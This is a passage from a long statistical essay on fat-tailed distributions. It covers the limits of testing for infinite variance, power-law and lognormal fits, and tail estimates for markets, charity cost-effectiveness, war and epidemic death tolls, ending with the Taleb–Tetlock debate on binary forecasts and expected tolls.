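
| Observations used | Hill estimate | Sample needed for 100 such observations |
|---|---|---|
| largest 10% | 1.06 | 1,000 |
| largest 1% | 1.48 | 10,000 |
| largest 0.1% | 1.81 | 100,000 |
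| largest 0.01% | 2.09 | 1 million |

An analyst who used the largest 100 of 10,000 draws would estimate α at about 1.5, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.8, and would wrongly conclude that the variance is infinite. The estimate keeps rising as the threshold rises, which is a warning sign, but the analyst would need far more data to see the rise clearly.

*Time-Varying Tails* (2026) points out that when a process changes over time, a single global threshold cuts the distribution at a different depth on different dates, so calm and turbulent periods contribute unequally to the estimate. The paper proposes a test of whether the tail index stayed constant.

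### What no sample can show

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the basic impossibility result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Canay (2021) gives a modern version in the lecture notes *Intro to Uniformity*. Suppose an analyst tests whether a mean is zero, assuming only that the variance is finite. If the test wrongly rejects zero at most 5 per cent of the time for every such distribution with mean zero, it also rejects zero at most 5 per cent of the time however far the mean is from zero.

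The proof, like Lugosi and Mendelson's, relies on rare values that most samples miss. Giving any distribution with mean zero an extra one-in-a-million chance of producing the value 10^12 raises its mean to about a million. But 99.9 per cent of samples of 1,000 are unaffected, so no test can reliably detect the change from a sample of that size.

The ordinary t-test fails in the opposite way. Suppose a quantity is nearly always about 0.00005 but is about −1 once in 19,500 draws, so that its mean is exactly zero. In 95 per cent of samples of 1,000, every observation is the same small positive number, and the test result is complete confidence that the mean is above zero.

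*A More Robust t-Test* (2020) notes that the result holds even if all moments exist, so assuming a finite variance does not avoid it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the equivalent for confidence intervals. Any interval that is valid for every finite-mean distribution of an unbounded quantity must have infinite expected length.

Bahadur and Savage conjectured that tests of whether a mean exists would fail too, and Romano (2004) settled the question in *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems*. The same argument applies to the variance. If the distribution in the worked example is cut off at a billion, its variance becomes finite. But the original exceeds a billion only once in a billion draws, so the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes such a value is about one in a million. A test that returned "infinite variance"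 for most samples from the original would therefore return it almost as often for the cut version, where it is wrong.

Finite variance is equally hard to establish. A one-in-a-billion chance of a draw from the worked example's distribution is enough to make a variance infinite, and almost no sample would reveal that chance.

*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) gives the general rule that a test can do better than guessing only if the two sets of distributions, including their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures, are some minimum distance apart. Distance here is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. Distributions with finite and infinite variance can be arbitrarily close by this measure.

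A known ceiling makes it possible to test claims about a mean. If a quantity must lie between 0 and 1, an analyst can use a single observation to test whether its mean is at most 0.3 or at least 0.5. The test rejects the lower range with a probability equal to the value observed, so it rejects at most 30 per cent of the time when the mean is at most 0.3, and at least 50 per cent of the time when the mean is at least 0.5. But the analyst has to know the ceiling from another source. *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution* (2012) proves that no test can establish from a sample whether a count has a largest possible value.

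### Tests that assume a regular tail

Several published tests are meant to detect infinite moments. The impossibility result doesn't apply to them because they assume that the tail beyond the data follows the same pattern as the part already seen, which rules out a distribution that stops at a billion.

The test in Trapani's *Testing for (In)Finite Moments* (2016) takes infinite variance as its null hypothesis. It relies on the fact that, as the sample grows, the average of the squared observations settles down if the variance is finite and grows without limit if it is infinite. The analyst rescales this average to remove its units and calls the result m. The analyst then draws many random numbers from a standard normal distribution, multiplies each by the square root of e^m, and counts how many of the products fall below a fixed value such as 1. If m is enormous, the products are so spread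 out that about half fall below 1, compared with about 59 per cent if m is 3, and 1,000 draws are enough to show the difference.

The test does not require choosing a threshold for the tail, a requirement Trapani considers the main weakness of the Hill estimator. But the number of artificial draws affects the result. If m is 10, the share below 1 is 50.3 per cent, and the difference from a half is easy to detect with ten million draws but not with 1,000. Trapani's theory limits the number of draws according to the sample size. Because the draws are random, two researchers with the same data can also reach different conclusions.

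*Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) applied this test to firm productivity by country and year. The variance appeared finite only in France in 2008–10 and Italy in 2009–10. Elsewhere the test failed to reject an infinite variance, which is weak evidence that the variance is infinite, because the test can also fail to reject when there is too little data.

Fedotenkov (2013), in *A bootstrap method to test for the existence of finite moments*, starts from the opposite hypothesis. If a mean is infinite, averages keep growing with the number of draws, so the average of a whole sample tends to exceed the averages of smaller subsamples. Applying the same test to the squared observations tests the variance. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) uses only the largest observations and assumes they follow the patterns of extreme value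 theory, the mathematics of sample maxima.

### Power law or lognormal

In practice the rival to a power law with infinite variance is usually a lognormal. Clauset and colleagues developed a procedure for comparing them:

1. Estimate the threshold and α as described above.
2. Simulate thousands of data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and find the share that lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. Reject the power law if this share is 10 per cent or less.
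3. Fit a lognormal to the same tail and compare how probable the observations are under each fit, with a test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

They applied it to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. The second step did not rule out a power law for 17 of them. The table shows six of the 24, with their exponents converted to tail indices.

| Data | α | Observations in the tail | Share of simulations with a worse fit | Comparison with the lognormal |
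|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | 0.95 | 2,958 | 49% | undecided |
| Populations of American cities | 1.37 | 580 | 76% | undecided |
| Customers hit by American blackouts | 1.3 | 59 | 62% | undecided |
| Telephone calls received in a day | 1.09 | 102,592 | 63% | favours lognormal |
| Californian earthquakes | 0.64 | 11,697 | 0% | favours lognormal |
| Citations of scientific papers | 2.16 | 3,455 | 20% | undecided |

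The best-fitting α was below 2 in 19 of the 24 data sets, which would mean infinite variance if those data followed a power law. But the comparison ruled out the lognormal, which has finite variance, for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law fitted that one badly too. The lognormal fitted better in 21 of the 24, and in five of these the difference was too large to put down to chance. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the lognormal, because the lognormal has two adjustable parameters above the threshold and the power law has one.

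Clauset and colleagues call the power law truly convincing only for word frequencies, and even there their comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. They conclude that the two distributions are so similar over realistic ranges that only an extremely large data set could tell them apart. In their simulations with 100 observations, the goodness-of-fit test could not reject a power law even when the data came from an exponential distribution, whose tail is far thinner.

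Taleb replies that a lognormal with high variance behaves like a power law in practice, so the distinction matters less than it seems. The Hill estimates in the earlier table support this, as does the lognormal's high κ. But the reply becomes weaker the further a forecaster extrapolates. Fitting a power law to the largest 1 per cent of a lognormal with σ = 2 gives α = 1.48. This fit overstates the average value above the threshold only modestly, at 3.1 times the threshold instead of 2.6. But it overstates the size of a one-in-a-million outcome by a factor of about four, and of a one-in-a-billion outcome by a factor of about 36.

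### Market prices

The longest-running argument about infinite variance concerns financial markets. In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed that price changes follow a stable distribution with α below 2, and estimated α at about 1.7 for cotton. Under this model, monthly and daily changes have distributions of the same shape, both with infinite variance.

One check that the economists Clive Granger and Daniel Orr suggested in 1972 was to plot the sample variance as the number of observations grows and see whether it settles. The plot is hard to interpret. With α = 1.7, the variance is infinite, but ten times as much data raises the typical sample variance by only about half. Even with α = 3, where the variance is finite, halving the error of the sample variance takes about eight times as much data.

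Most researchers turned against infinite variance for two reasons. First, monthly price changes look much closer to a normal distribution than daily ones, which should happen if the variance is finite but not under a stable distribution. Second, estimates from longer records put α near 3. Fifty years of daily prices contain about 12,600 observations, and an estimate of 3 from the largest 500 moves has an interval from about 2.7 to 3.3, far from 2. Large moves tend to cluster, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 independent draws, but the interval would have to be several times wider to reach 2.

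This evidence is strong against Mandelbrot's original proposal but weaker against milder forms of infinite variance. A stable distribution with α = 1.9 looks almost normal except in its remote tail, and the Hill estimator at the usual thresholds gives a figure well above 2 for it. Typical moves do not separate this case well from finite variance either. A typical 21-day move is about 4.6 times a typical one-day move if the variance is finite and 5.0 times at α = 1.9, compared with 6.0 times at α = 1.7. Only the most extreme days could distinguish the two cases, and there are few such days. The estimate of 2.3 from the six largest upward moves in Taleb's data has a standard error of about 0.9.

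In Edge's *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, Taleb concluded that nobody could ever determine how fat the tails of such data were. He is right about the most remote part of the tail, as the result of Bahadur and Savage guarantees. But researchers have narrowed down α a good deal for the range that the records cover, and they now usually assume a finite variance with an infinite or barely finite fourth moment.

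### The cost-effectiveness of health programmes

Charity researchers have fewer and less accurate observations. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated α from the best 20 or 30 programmes in each of three fields, and found 0.6 for education, 1.02 for health and 1.8 for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A reader objected that the post had fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, the method that Clauset and colleagues warn against. Even with a better method, an estimate of 1.8 from 20 observations would have an interval from 1.0 to 2.6.

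Michael Dickens used a sounder method to fit a Pareto distribution to 93 estimates of the healthy life gained per dollar from global health programmes, taken from the third edition of the Disease Control Priorities report. He found α = 1.11. The Pareto distribution fitted the data well, but so did a lognormal.

These figures are estimates of cost-effectiveness, and errors in them make the tail look heavier. Dickens simulated this by drawing true values from a Pareto distribution and multiplying each by a lognormal error. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, a true α of 1.15 gave an average estimate of 1.11. With a log standard deviation of 1, which puts about a third of the estimates wrong by more than a factor of 2.7, a true α of 1.8 also gave an average estimate of 1.11.

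Errors of this kind do not change the tail index of the estimates, because every moment of a lognormal error is finite. Far enough out, the estimates still follow a power law with α = 1.8. But with errors that large, the power law becomes visible only beyond about 45 times the minimum. About one estimate in 200 is that large, so a list of 93 programmes would probably contain none. With 10,000 simulated programmes, Dickens could see that the estimates no longer fitted a Pareto distribution, but 93 programmes are too few to show this.

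The choice between 1.11 and 1.8 matters to donors even though both imply infinite variance. At 1.11, a programme that beats a given standard has an 8 per cent chance of beating it tenfold, compared with 1.6 per cent at 1.8, so a search for exceptional programmes succeeds much more often. The mean is about ten times the minimum at 1.11 and just over twice the minimum at 1.8.

Finite variance also remains possible. When errors were large, Dickens's simulated estimates rose by only about 0.07 for each increase of 0.2 in the true α, so a true α of 2.2 would give an average estimate of about 1.25. The estimates from 93 programmes had a standard deviation of 0.27 even when errors were small, so an estimate of 1.11 would be unremarkable. The accuracy of the original estimates therefore matters more here than the shape of the fitted curve, and the charity evaluator GiveWell found errors in the deworming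 figure in the report's previous edition.

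## Deaths in wars and epidemics

Historical death tolls share the weaknesses of the health data, and much of the public dispute over Taleb's claims has been about two of these records, one of wars and one of epidemics. In both, the fitted α is well below 1, so the mean as well as the variance would be infinite if the world's population did not limit the toll. The practical disagreements are about how far the expected toll exceeds the historical average, and whether a few quiet decades show that the danger has fallen.

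### Two thousand years of conflict

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the world has gradually become more peaceful over several millennia. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, recounts that Pinker called the period since the Second World War the "Long Peace". Taleb called that peace a statistical illusion. Pinker answered in 2012 that his book describes past declines and does not claim that a catastrophic war has become impossible. That answer is compatible with Taleb's view of the tail, so the remaining question is whether the record shows any decline in war.

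Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included. Because Pinker measures violence relative to population, they also analysed a version with each toll scaled up to today's world population. This raises the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China from an estimated 13 million deaths to about 390 million. They warn that the 13 million estimate could itself be ten times too high.

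They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which behaves like a Pareto distribution at large values but has an extra scale parameter. They estimated α at 0.67 for the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and at 0.63 for the rescaled tolls, each with a standard error of about 0.05. They then removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold at random, 100,000 times, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99 per cent of the samples.

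Removing conflicts at random shows that the estimate does not depend on a few of them, but it cannot reveal errors that are all in the same direction. Historians group decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, which makes old conflicts look larger. In the 2020 book, Taleb splits any conflict longer than 25 years into 25-year pieces, a length acknowledged as arbitrary in the original paper.

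For conflicts with rescaled death tolls above 145,000, the sample mean is 17.7 million deaths. The reported shadow mean, computed from the fitted tail with a ceiling of 7.2 billion deaths, is 36.9 million. Recalculating the shadow mean from the printed estimates gives about 30 million, with a range of 22 to 42 million if 1/α changes by one standard error in either direction. The shadow mean is therefore probably higher than the sample mean, by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4.

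The case against a decline in war rests mainly on the long, irregular gaps between large wars. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths started 93 years apart on average, and the gaps differed from that average by 114 years on average. Sixty years without one is therefore weak evidence of change. If such wars start at random at that rate, the chance of having none in a given 60-year period is 52 per cent. The chance falls to 5 per cent for a period of about 280 years.

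The 93-year average gap understates the modern rate of such wars, because a war that kills 5 million people was much less likely when the world held 200 million. Rescaling death tolls for population shortens the average gap to 35 years, which gives a 60-year quiet period an 18 per cent chance. Such a period is still unremarkable, but it is stronger evidence of a change than it is with the raw figures.

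Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether large conflicts since 1500 started at a constant average rate, independently of one another (a Poisson process). The gaps between conflicts fitted that pattern, and the number of conflicts in successive periods did not differ significantly. This test covers only how often wars start, so it could miss a change in how many people they kill.

### Interstate wars since 1823

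The Correlates of War project keeps a narrower record that avoids many of the problems with ancient sources. It lists wars between states that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, a count that leaves out most civilians. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restates an analysis first published in 2018 of the 95 such wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. The sizes of the 51 wars above 7,061 deaths fit a power law with α = 0.53 (standard error 0.07). Clauset quotes the exponent of the density, which is α + 1 = 1.53.

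Clauset then asked whether the years after 1940 look unusual. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To simulate histories with no trend, he kept the actual starting years of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. In 62 per cent of these histories, some stretch of 64 years or more contained five or fewer large wars.

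That percentage includes quiet periods anywhere in the record, so it is larger than the chance of one in the last 64 years alone. If each of the 24 large wars was equally likely to start in any year from 1823 to 2003, the chance that five or fewer started after 1939 is about 10 per cent. This is still above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, but much closer to it.

A test on so few wars would also often miss a real change. If the rate of large wars had halved in 1940, a comparison of this kind would detect it only about four times in ten. Clauset accepts that the analysis cannot rule out a change, but concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic. Yet a halving, which these data could easily miss, would matter a great deal to the people spared.

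Clauset simulated wars beyond 2003 at the historical rate and compared them with a future in which large wars continued to occur only once every 12.8 years. The peace would have to last about 100 more years to be statistically distinguishable from the historical pattern, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all.

*Forecasting*, the survey to which Cirillo contributed, overstates the point in claiming that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". It quotes a nineteenth-century author who, just after a new war had begun, took nearly forty years of peace as a sign that wars were dying out. But there were five large wars where the full record would lead one to expect about 8.5, and a count of five is about twice as probable if the rate has halved than if it has stayed the same. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely should now favour the lower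 rate by about two to one.

Clauset also estimates a 43 per cent chance that a century will include a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War. The estimate depends heavily on α. From the fitted tail alone, the chance is about 23 per cent if α is one standard error higher and 55 per cent if it is one standard error lower.

### Looking for a change point

A change-point analysis uses data on every war, unlike a test that counts only the largest quarter. For each possible date, the analyst fits one distribution to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, then looks for the date at which the two fits best describe the record.

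Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 and found that battle deaths most probably changed for the better in 1950, with the Korean War. Their formula covers all 95 wars. In a talk at the University of Oslo, Hjort explained that for very large wars, the chance of exceeding a size z falls as a constant divided by a power of z, and the exponent is the tail index.

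The date of the break is uncertain. The same group had earlier calculated that the peaceful period began in 1965, during the Vietnam War, and PRIO reported that Pinker was excited by that result. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the numbers killed before and after the break clearly differ, even though the date is unclear. The same article reports that Clauset thinks the data are not good enough to support Pinker's claim that the world has become more peaceful.

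Other researchers have found different dates. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used methods designed for heavy-tailed data and found changes as early as the first half of the nineteenth century. According to the University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), they also found that the world has been more peaceful over the past 30 years. If the level of violence has shifted several times in two centuries, it could rise again.

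Clauset's result and the change points are compatible because the methods respond to different parts of the distribution. A change-point analysis of wars of all sizes can detect that the typical war has become smaller, but there is little data on the largest wars, since only five wars since 1940 passed Clauset's threshold. With five observations, an estimate of 0.53 for α has a standard error of 0.24.

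When the typical toll falls, the risk of a huge one falls by a smaller proportion. If every war became half as deadly and α stayed at 0.53, the chance of exceeding any very large toll would fall by only 31 per cent (a factor of 2^0.53). If the maximum possible toll stayed fixed, the expected toll would fall by about the same percentage.

### The toll of the next war

The two records cover different kinds of war, so the forecaster has to decide which kind the question is about. The table uses the fitted tails and, for Clauset's record, cuts off the distribution at two ceilings, since nobody knows how many soldiers a war could kill.

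| Next event | Median toll | Expected toll |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with over 25,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb, ceiling of 7.2 billion | 135,000 | 7.8 million |
| Interstate war, battle deaths, Clauset, ceiling of 100 million | 8,000 | 380,000 |
| Interstate war, battle deaths, Clauset, ceiling of 1 billion | 8,000 | 1.1 million |

The medians are fairly secure because dozens of wars lie on either side of them, though a forecaster who accepts the change point should lower them. The expected tolls come mostly from wars larger than nearly all on record. In the first row, the next conflict has only about a 4 per cent chance of exceeding its expected toll. The Second World War alone raises the average of Clauset's record by 175,000 battle deaths per war.

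### Seventy-two epidemics

Epidemics are harder to count than wars, and the record is smaller. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb used a list of 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020. They fitted a generalised Pareto tail to the 25 largest and estimated α at about 0.62. The usual 95 per cent interval for α runs from about 0.4 to 1.7.

That interval includes finite means, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. It argues that the variance would still be infinite if one ignored the ceiling, and the interval does exclude an α of 2, though only narrowly. The paper favours an infinite mean partly because the single worst event, the Black Death, accounts for about 39 per cent of all deaths in the record, or 137.5 million. If the mean is finite, the worst event's share should shrink towards zero as the record grows.

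To test the estimate, they changed every toll at random by up to 20 per cent, 10,000 times, and α stayed below 1 each time. It also stayed below 1 each time they deleted between one and seven epidemics at random.

### The selection-bias objection

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) replied in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that the 72 epidemics are the most noticed ones, "a sample with astounding selection bias". The first epidemic on the list to originate in sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, dated from 1920. They suggest that tens of millions of outbreaks must have killed a couple of people, and that thousands must have killed more than 1,000, most of them without leaving a historical record. For example, a coronavirus called OC43 may have entered humans around 1890 and killed over a million people in what was thought to be a bad influenza year.

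Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory is designed to study extremes, and that they were studying only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. They also drew nine random sets of 30 epidemics from the 72 and fitted a straight line to each on logarithmic scales. The estimates of α were similar and all below 1.

If epidemic death tolls follow a Pareto distribution above some threshold, discarding everything below it leaves the tail exponent α unchanged, so outbreaks with a handful of deaths are irrelevant to the tail. But omitting smaller outbreaks does change the expected toll of the next one. Suppose 2,000 outbreaks each killed more than 1,000 people, and the record missed only ones with fewer than 200,000 deaths. The chance that such an outbreak kills more than 200,000 is then 1 in 80, not the 1 in 3 that the record implies, and the expected toll falls in nearly the same proportion.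 The expected number of deaths per century hardly changes, because large epidemics are as frequent as before.

The reply also fails if, among epidemics above the threshold, the record misses smaller ones more often than larger ones. Suppose the chance that historians recorded an epidemic rose with the cube root of its toll. The tail index of the recorded tolls would then be lower than the true one by 1/3, so a true α of 0.95 would look like 0.62. Deleting epidemics at random cannot reveal this bias, because the remaining epidemics have the same bias as the full list.

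Corral found signs that the list of epidemics is incomplete. The earlier half, which ends in 1813, includes only two of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths. The only entry between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death. A history of epidemics in Spain includes ten with more than 10,000 deaths that the list leaves out. The gaps are clearest among small epidemics, and nobody has measured how many with more than 200,000 deaths are missing.

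Ioannidis and colleagues also doubted that a Pareto distribution fits the tolls better than a gamma distribution fits their logarithms. Under the gamma alternative, the tolls would still have a fat tail. A gamma distribution falls roughly as e^(−bt) for large t, so if the logarithm of the toll follows one, the chance that the toll exceeds x falls roughly as x^(−b), where b is the tail index.

### Other tails for the same data

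A lognormal distribution, which has no power-law tail, fits the epidemic data well. Corral fitted one to all 72 epidemics, with a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, and it passed a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.94. A pure power law passed only above about 33,000 deaths, where α was 0.34. Raising the threshold to 360,000 gave an α of 0.45, and the highest thresholds gave values above 1. Simulated lognormal data showed a similarly steady rise, which a true power law would not. The generalised Pareto's scale parameter accounts for some of this departure from a power law, which helps to explain its higher estimate of 0.62.

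Corral simulated ten sets of 72 lognormal death tolls and repeated the checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used. The worst event's share of total deaths did not reach zero in the simulated data either, although the lognormal has a finite mean. A further test favored the power law for the 21 largest epidemics and the lognormal when smaller ones were included. In the simulated lognormal data, the same test also supported a power law for the largest values, about 23 of them on average. The results were similar for the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, a set that excludes the Black Death.

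Corral claims only that the data cannot settle whether the lognormal is true. Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. Outbreaks stay small if R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1. If R is above 1, an outbreak may spread until people act to stop it, and their measures tend to push R back towards 1. When R is exactly 1, the simplest model of contagion gives a power law with α = ½. Corral calls the model highly idealised and adds that it does not strengthen the evidence from the record.

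Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, built a much larger record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, excluding those that vaccines or effective treatments ended. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They found that a generalised Pareto distribution with α = 0.71 fits the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude. The fit changed little when they altered each intensity at random by up to 50 per cent.

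The tail index of 0.71 is for epidemic intensity, not total deaths, and the two differ because a long epidemic can kill many people at a low intensity. Marani and colleagues chose intensity partly because it has no upper bound, but in practice it is limited, since an epidemic that lasts a year or more cannot kill more than everyone alive. A good fit to this family also does not rule out a lognormal, for the reasons Corral gives.

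In their record, the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They estimate that the average wait for an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu of 1918–20 was 91 years at the time but is 400 years today, and that it would fall to about 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often. Unlike the studies that assume a constant rate of large wars, they let the frequency change over time, but they too assume that the distribution of sizes never changes.

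### The toll of the next epidemic

The competing tails imply similar death tolls for the typical epidemic, but their expected tolls differ much more. The table applies to an epidemic that will kill at least 1,000 people and is like the 72 on the list. The ceiling is 7.7 billion deaths, and the Corral rows cut off the fitted distributions there.

| Basis | Median toll | Expected toll |
|---|---|---|
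| Plain record | 76,000 | 4.9 million |
| Lognormal, Corral | 71,000 | 11 million |
| Generalised Pareto above 200,000, Cirillo and Taleb | 76,000 | 20 million |
| Power law above 33,000, Corral | 55,000 | 35 million |

Cirillo and Taleb give 7 million for the third row, which is too low because they treat the shadow mean for all 72 epidemics as if it covered only the largest third. The 20 million figure is uncertain because changing 1/α by one standard error moves it to about 5 million or 51 million.

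The lognormal has finite moments, but its mean also depends on the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the mean would be about 26 million, and more than half of that would come from tolls larger than the world's population. Corral also calculated the expected toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The average of the 18 such epidemics on record is 21 million, the lognormal gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives an infinite expected toll. None of the three estimates includes a ceiling, and Corral warns that adding one makes the answer depend on how the tail falls near the ceiling.

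If the list has missed many smaller epidemics, every figure in the table is too high for an outbreak picked at random from all those that kill 1,000 people. The larger record also suggests these figures are too high, because about 62 per cent of its epidemics had an intensity known or presumed to be below the equivalent of about 8,000 deaths a year in today's population.

The forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give past epidemics once something is known about the new one. Taleb and colleagues hold that knowledge of a disease may change the scale of a pandemic but not its tail properties. Ioannidis and colleagues hold that forecasters should drop extreme scenarios once solid evidence contradicts them. For a single outbreak, the second view is closer to the truth, because evidence can lower the maximum possible toll. If a virus kills at most 0.5 per cent of the people it infects,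 it cannot kill more than 40 million of the world's 8 billion people, unless it mutates or hospitals collapse. Cutting off Corral's lognormal at 40 million lowers the expected toll from 11 million to about 1.4 million, but lowers the median only from 71,000 to 64,000.

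## Forecasting whether and forecasting how much

Estimates of the expected toll of the next epidemic range from about 5 million to 35 million deaths, depending on which tail one fits. Forecasters usually answer a narrower question, such as whether an outbreak will kill more than a million people. Taleb's main complaint about forecasting research is that a person can answer such questions well and still estimate the expected toll very poorly.

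### The probability and the expected amount

For any threshold K, the survival function S(K) gives the chance of passing it. The expected amount above K is the part of the mean that comes from outcomes larger than K, so it also depends on how far past K they go. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write it as a sum:

expected amount above K = K × S(K) + area under the survival function beyond K

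K × S(K) would equal the expected amount if every outcome above the threshold had a size of exactly K. Under a normal distribution with mean zero, it makes up 92 per cent of the expected amount at a threshold with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded. Under a Pareto distribution, the average size above a threshold is a fixed multiple of the threshold, so the expected amount is α/(α − 1) times K × S(K). Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, puts this multiple at more than seven for the 80/20 rule.

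Suppose a quantity has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, and a forecaster cares about outcomes above 100.

| | α = 1.15 | α = 1.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 100 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Average size of the outcomes above 100 | 767 | 2,100 | 2.7 |
| Contribution of those outcomes to the mean | 3.8 | 16.7 | 4.3 |

The two values of α differ by less than the standard error of an estimate of α from 100 observations. Moving between them changes the probability by a factor of 1.6 and the expected amount by a factor of 4.3.

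A forecaster who believes that α is 1.15 when it is really 1.05 would look well calibrated on yes-or-no questions, because events would seem to happen about as often as predicted. The forecaster gives an event a 0.5 per cent chance when the right figure is 0.8 per cent. Over 400 such questions, the forecaster would expect two events and typically see about three. A standard significance test would need about 5,300 such questions to detect the error four times out of five.

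The error also has little effect on the forecaster's scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. This forecaster's expected Brier score would be only 0.1 per cent worse than a perfect forecaster's. Under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises calling an event nearly impossible when it then happens, the gap would be 1.6 per cent.

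The gap between probability and amount comes from α approaching 1, not from α falling below 2. At the same threshold, lowering α from 3.1 to 3.0 multiplies the chance by 1.6, as does lowering it from 1.6 to 1.5. The expected amount grows by a factor of 1.6 in the first case, because the average size above the threshold barely changes, and by a factor of 1.8 in the second.

The probability and the amount can move in opposite directions even when the variance is finite. Taleb's example is a lognormal quantity whose mean stays fixed while its spread grows. If σ rises from 1 to 2, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31 to 16 per cent, while the share of the mean that comes from outcomes above it rises from 69 to 84 per cent. In venture capital, riskier projects similarly succeed less often but pay more when they do.

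Taleb goes further and claims that when kurtosis rises, the chance of exceeding a threshold in the tails and the expected amount almost always move in opposite directions. This is true only for moderate thresholds. Replacing a normal distribution with a Student t that has three degrees of freedom and the same variance lowers the chance of exceeding two standard deviations from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent but raises the expected amount by 18 per cent. At three standard deviations both rise, the chance about fivefold and the amount about sevenfold.

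### Being right and losing money

Traders have long known that a correct prediction does not guarantee a profit. Taleb describes a trader who told his manager that the market would probably go up, while holding a position that would gain if it fell. His forecast and his position were consistent, because a market that will probably rise can still have a negative expected change. If it has a 70 per cent chance of rising by 1 and a 30 per cent chance of falling by 10, its expected change is −2.3.

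Taleb also considers funds that bet on calm markets. Such a fund might gain 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the day's price move in standard deviations, and predict that the average move over a week will be less than 1. If five days have moves of 1 and two have none, the average move is 0.71 and the fund gains 2. If six days have no move and one has a move of 5, the average is again 0.71, but the fund loses 18. The prediction is right in both cases. Taleb cites a real case from 2007, when Morgan Stanley foresaw a fall in the property market but lost 10 billion dollars on a bet that would pay off in a mild decline and lose heavily in a severe one.

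Taleb also uses the distinction against psychologists who conclude that people overestimate rare dangers such as floods and botulism. If people answer with the expected harm in mind, a stated probability several times too high could reflect a sensible view of a fat-tailed risk. The error could therefore be harmless, but the argument includes no evidence that people answer this way. The adjusted figure also isn't always a valid probability, since it can exceed 100 per cent. Taleb gives 110 per cent, marked "sic", for an event with a 10 per cent chance and α = 1.1.

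### Taleb and Tetlock

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs forecasting tournaments, call yes-or-no bets "binaries" and open-ended exposures "vanilla". These terms come from options trading and match the simple and complex payoffs of Taleb's fourth quadrant. Taleb and Tetlock warn that using binary bets to protect against vanilla exposures can be disastrous. In a passage reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, they observe that a few people in the early twentieth century foresaw a war between Europe's great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill 20 million.

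The collaboration did not last. On Twitter, Tetlock described the paper as unfinished and blamed the break partly on Taleb's conduct on the platform. He also attributed it to a disagreement over whether people must put probabilities on tail risks. Tetlock thinks they must, because nobody can prepare for every threat and so governments have to set priorities.

The dispute was public on Twitter by 2019 and then moved into the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Tetlock calls the people who do best in his tournaments "superforecasters". Taleb and colleagues called the tournaments a "masquerade" that uses sports-like contests to build survival functions for rare disasters, and they recommend extreme value theory for that job instead. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournaments never had that aim. An American intelligence agency sponsored them to improve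 its analysts' judgement, which required questions that could be settled soon. The organisers chose questions that they thought had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being answered yes. On more than 400 of these questions over four years, the programme's Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than its competitors'.

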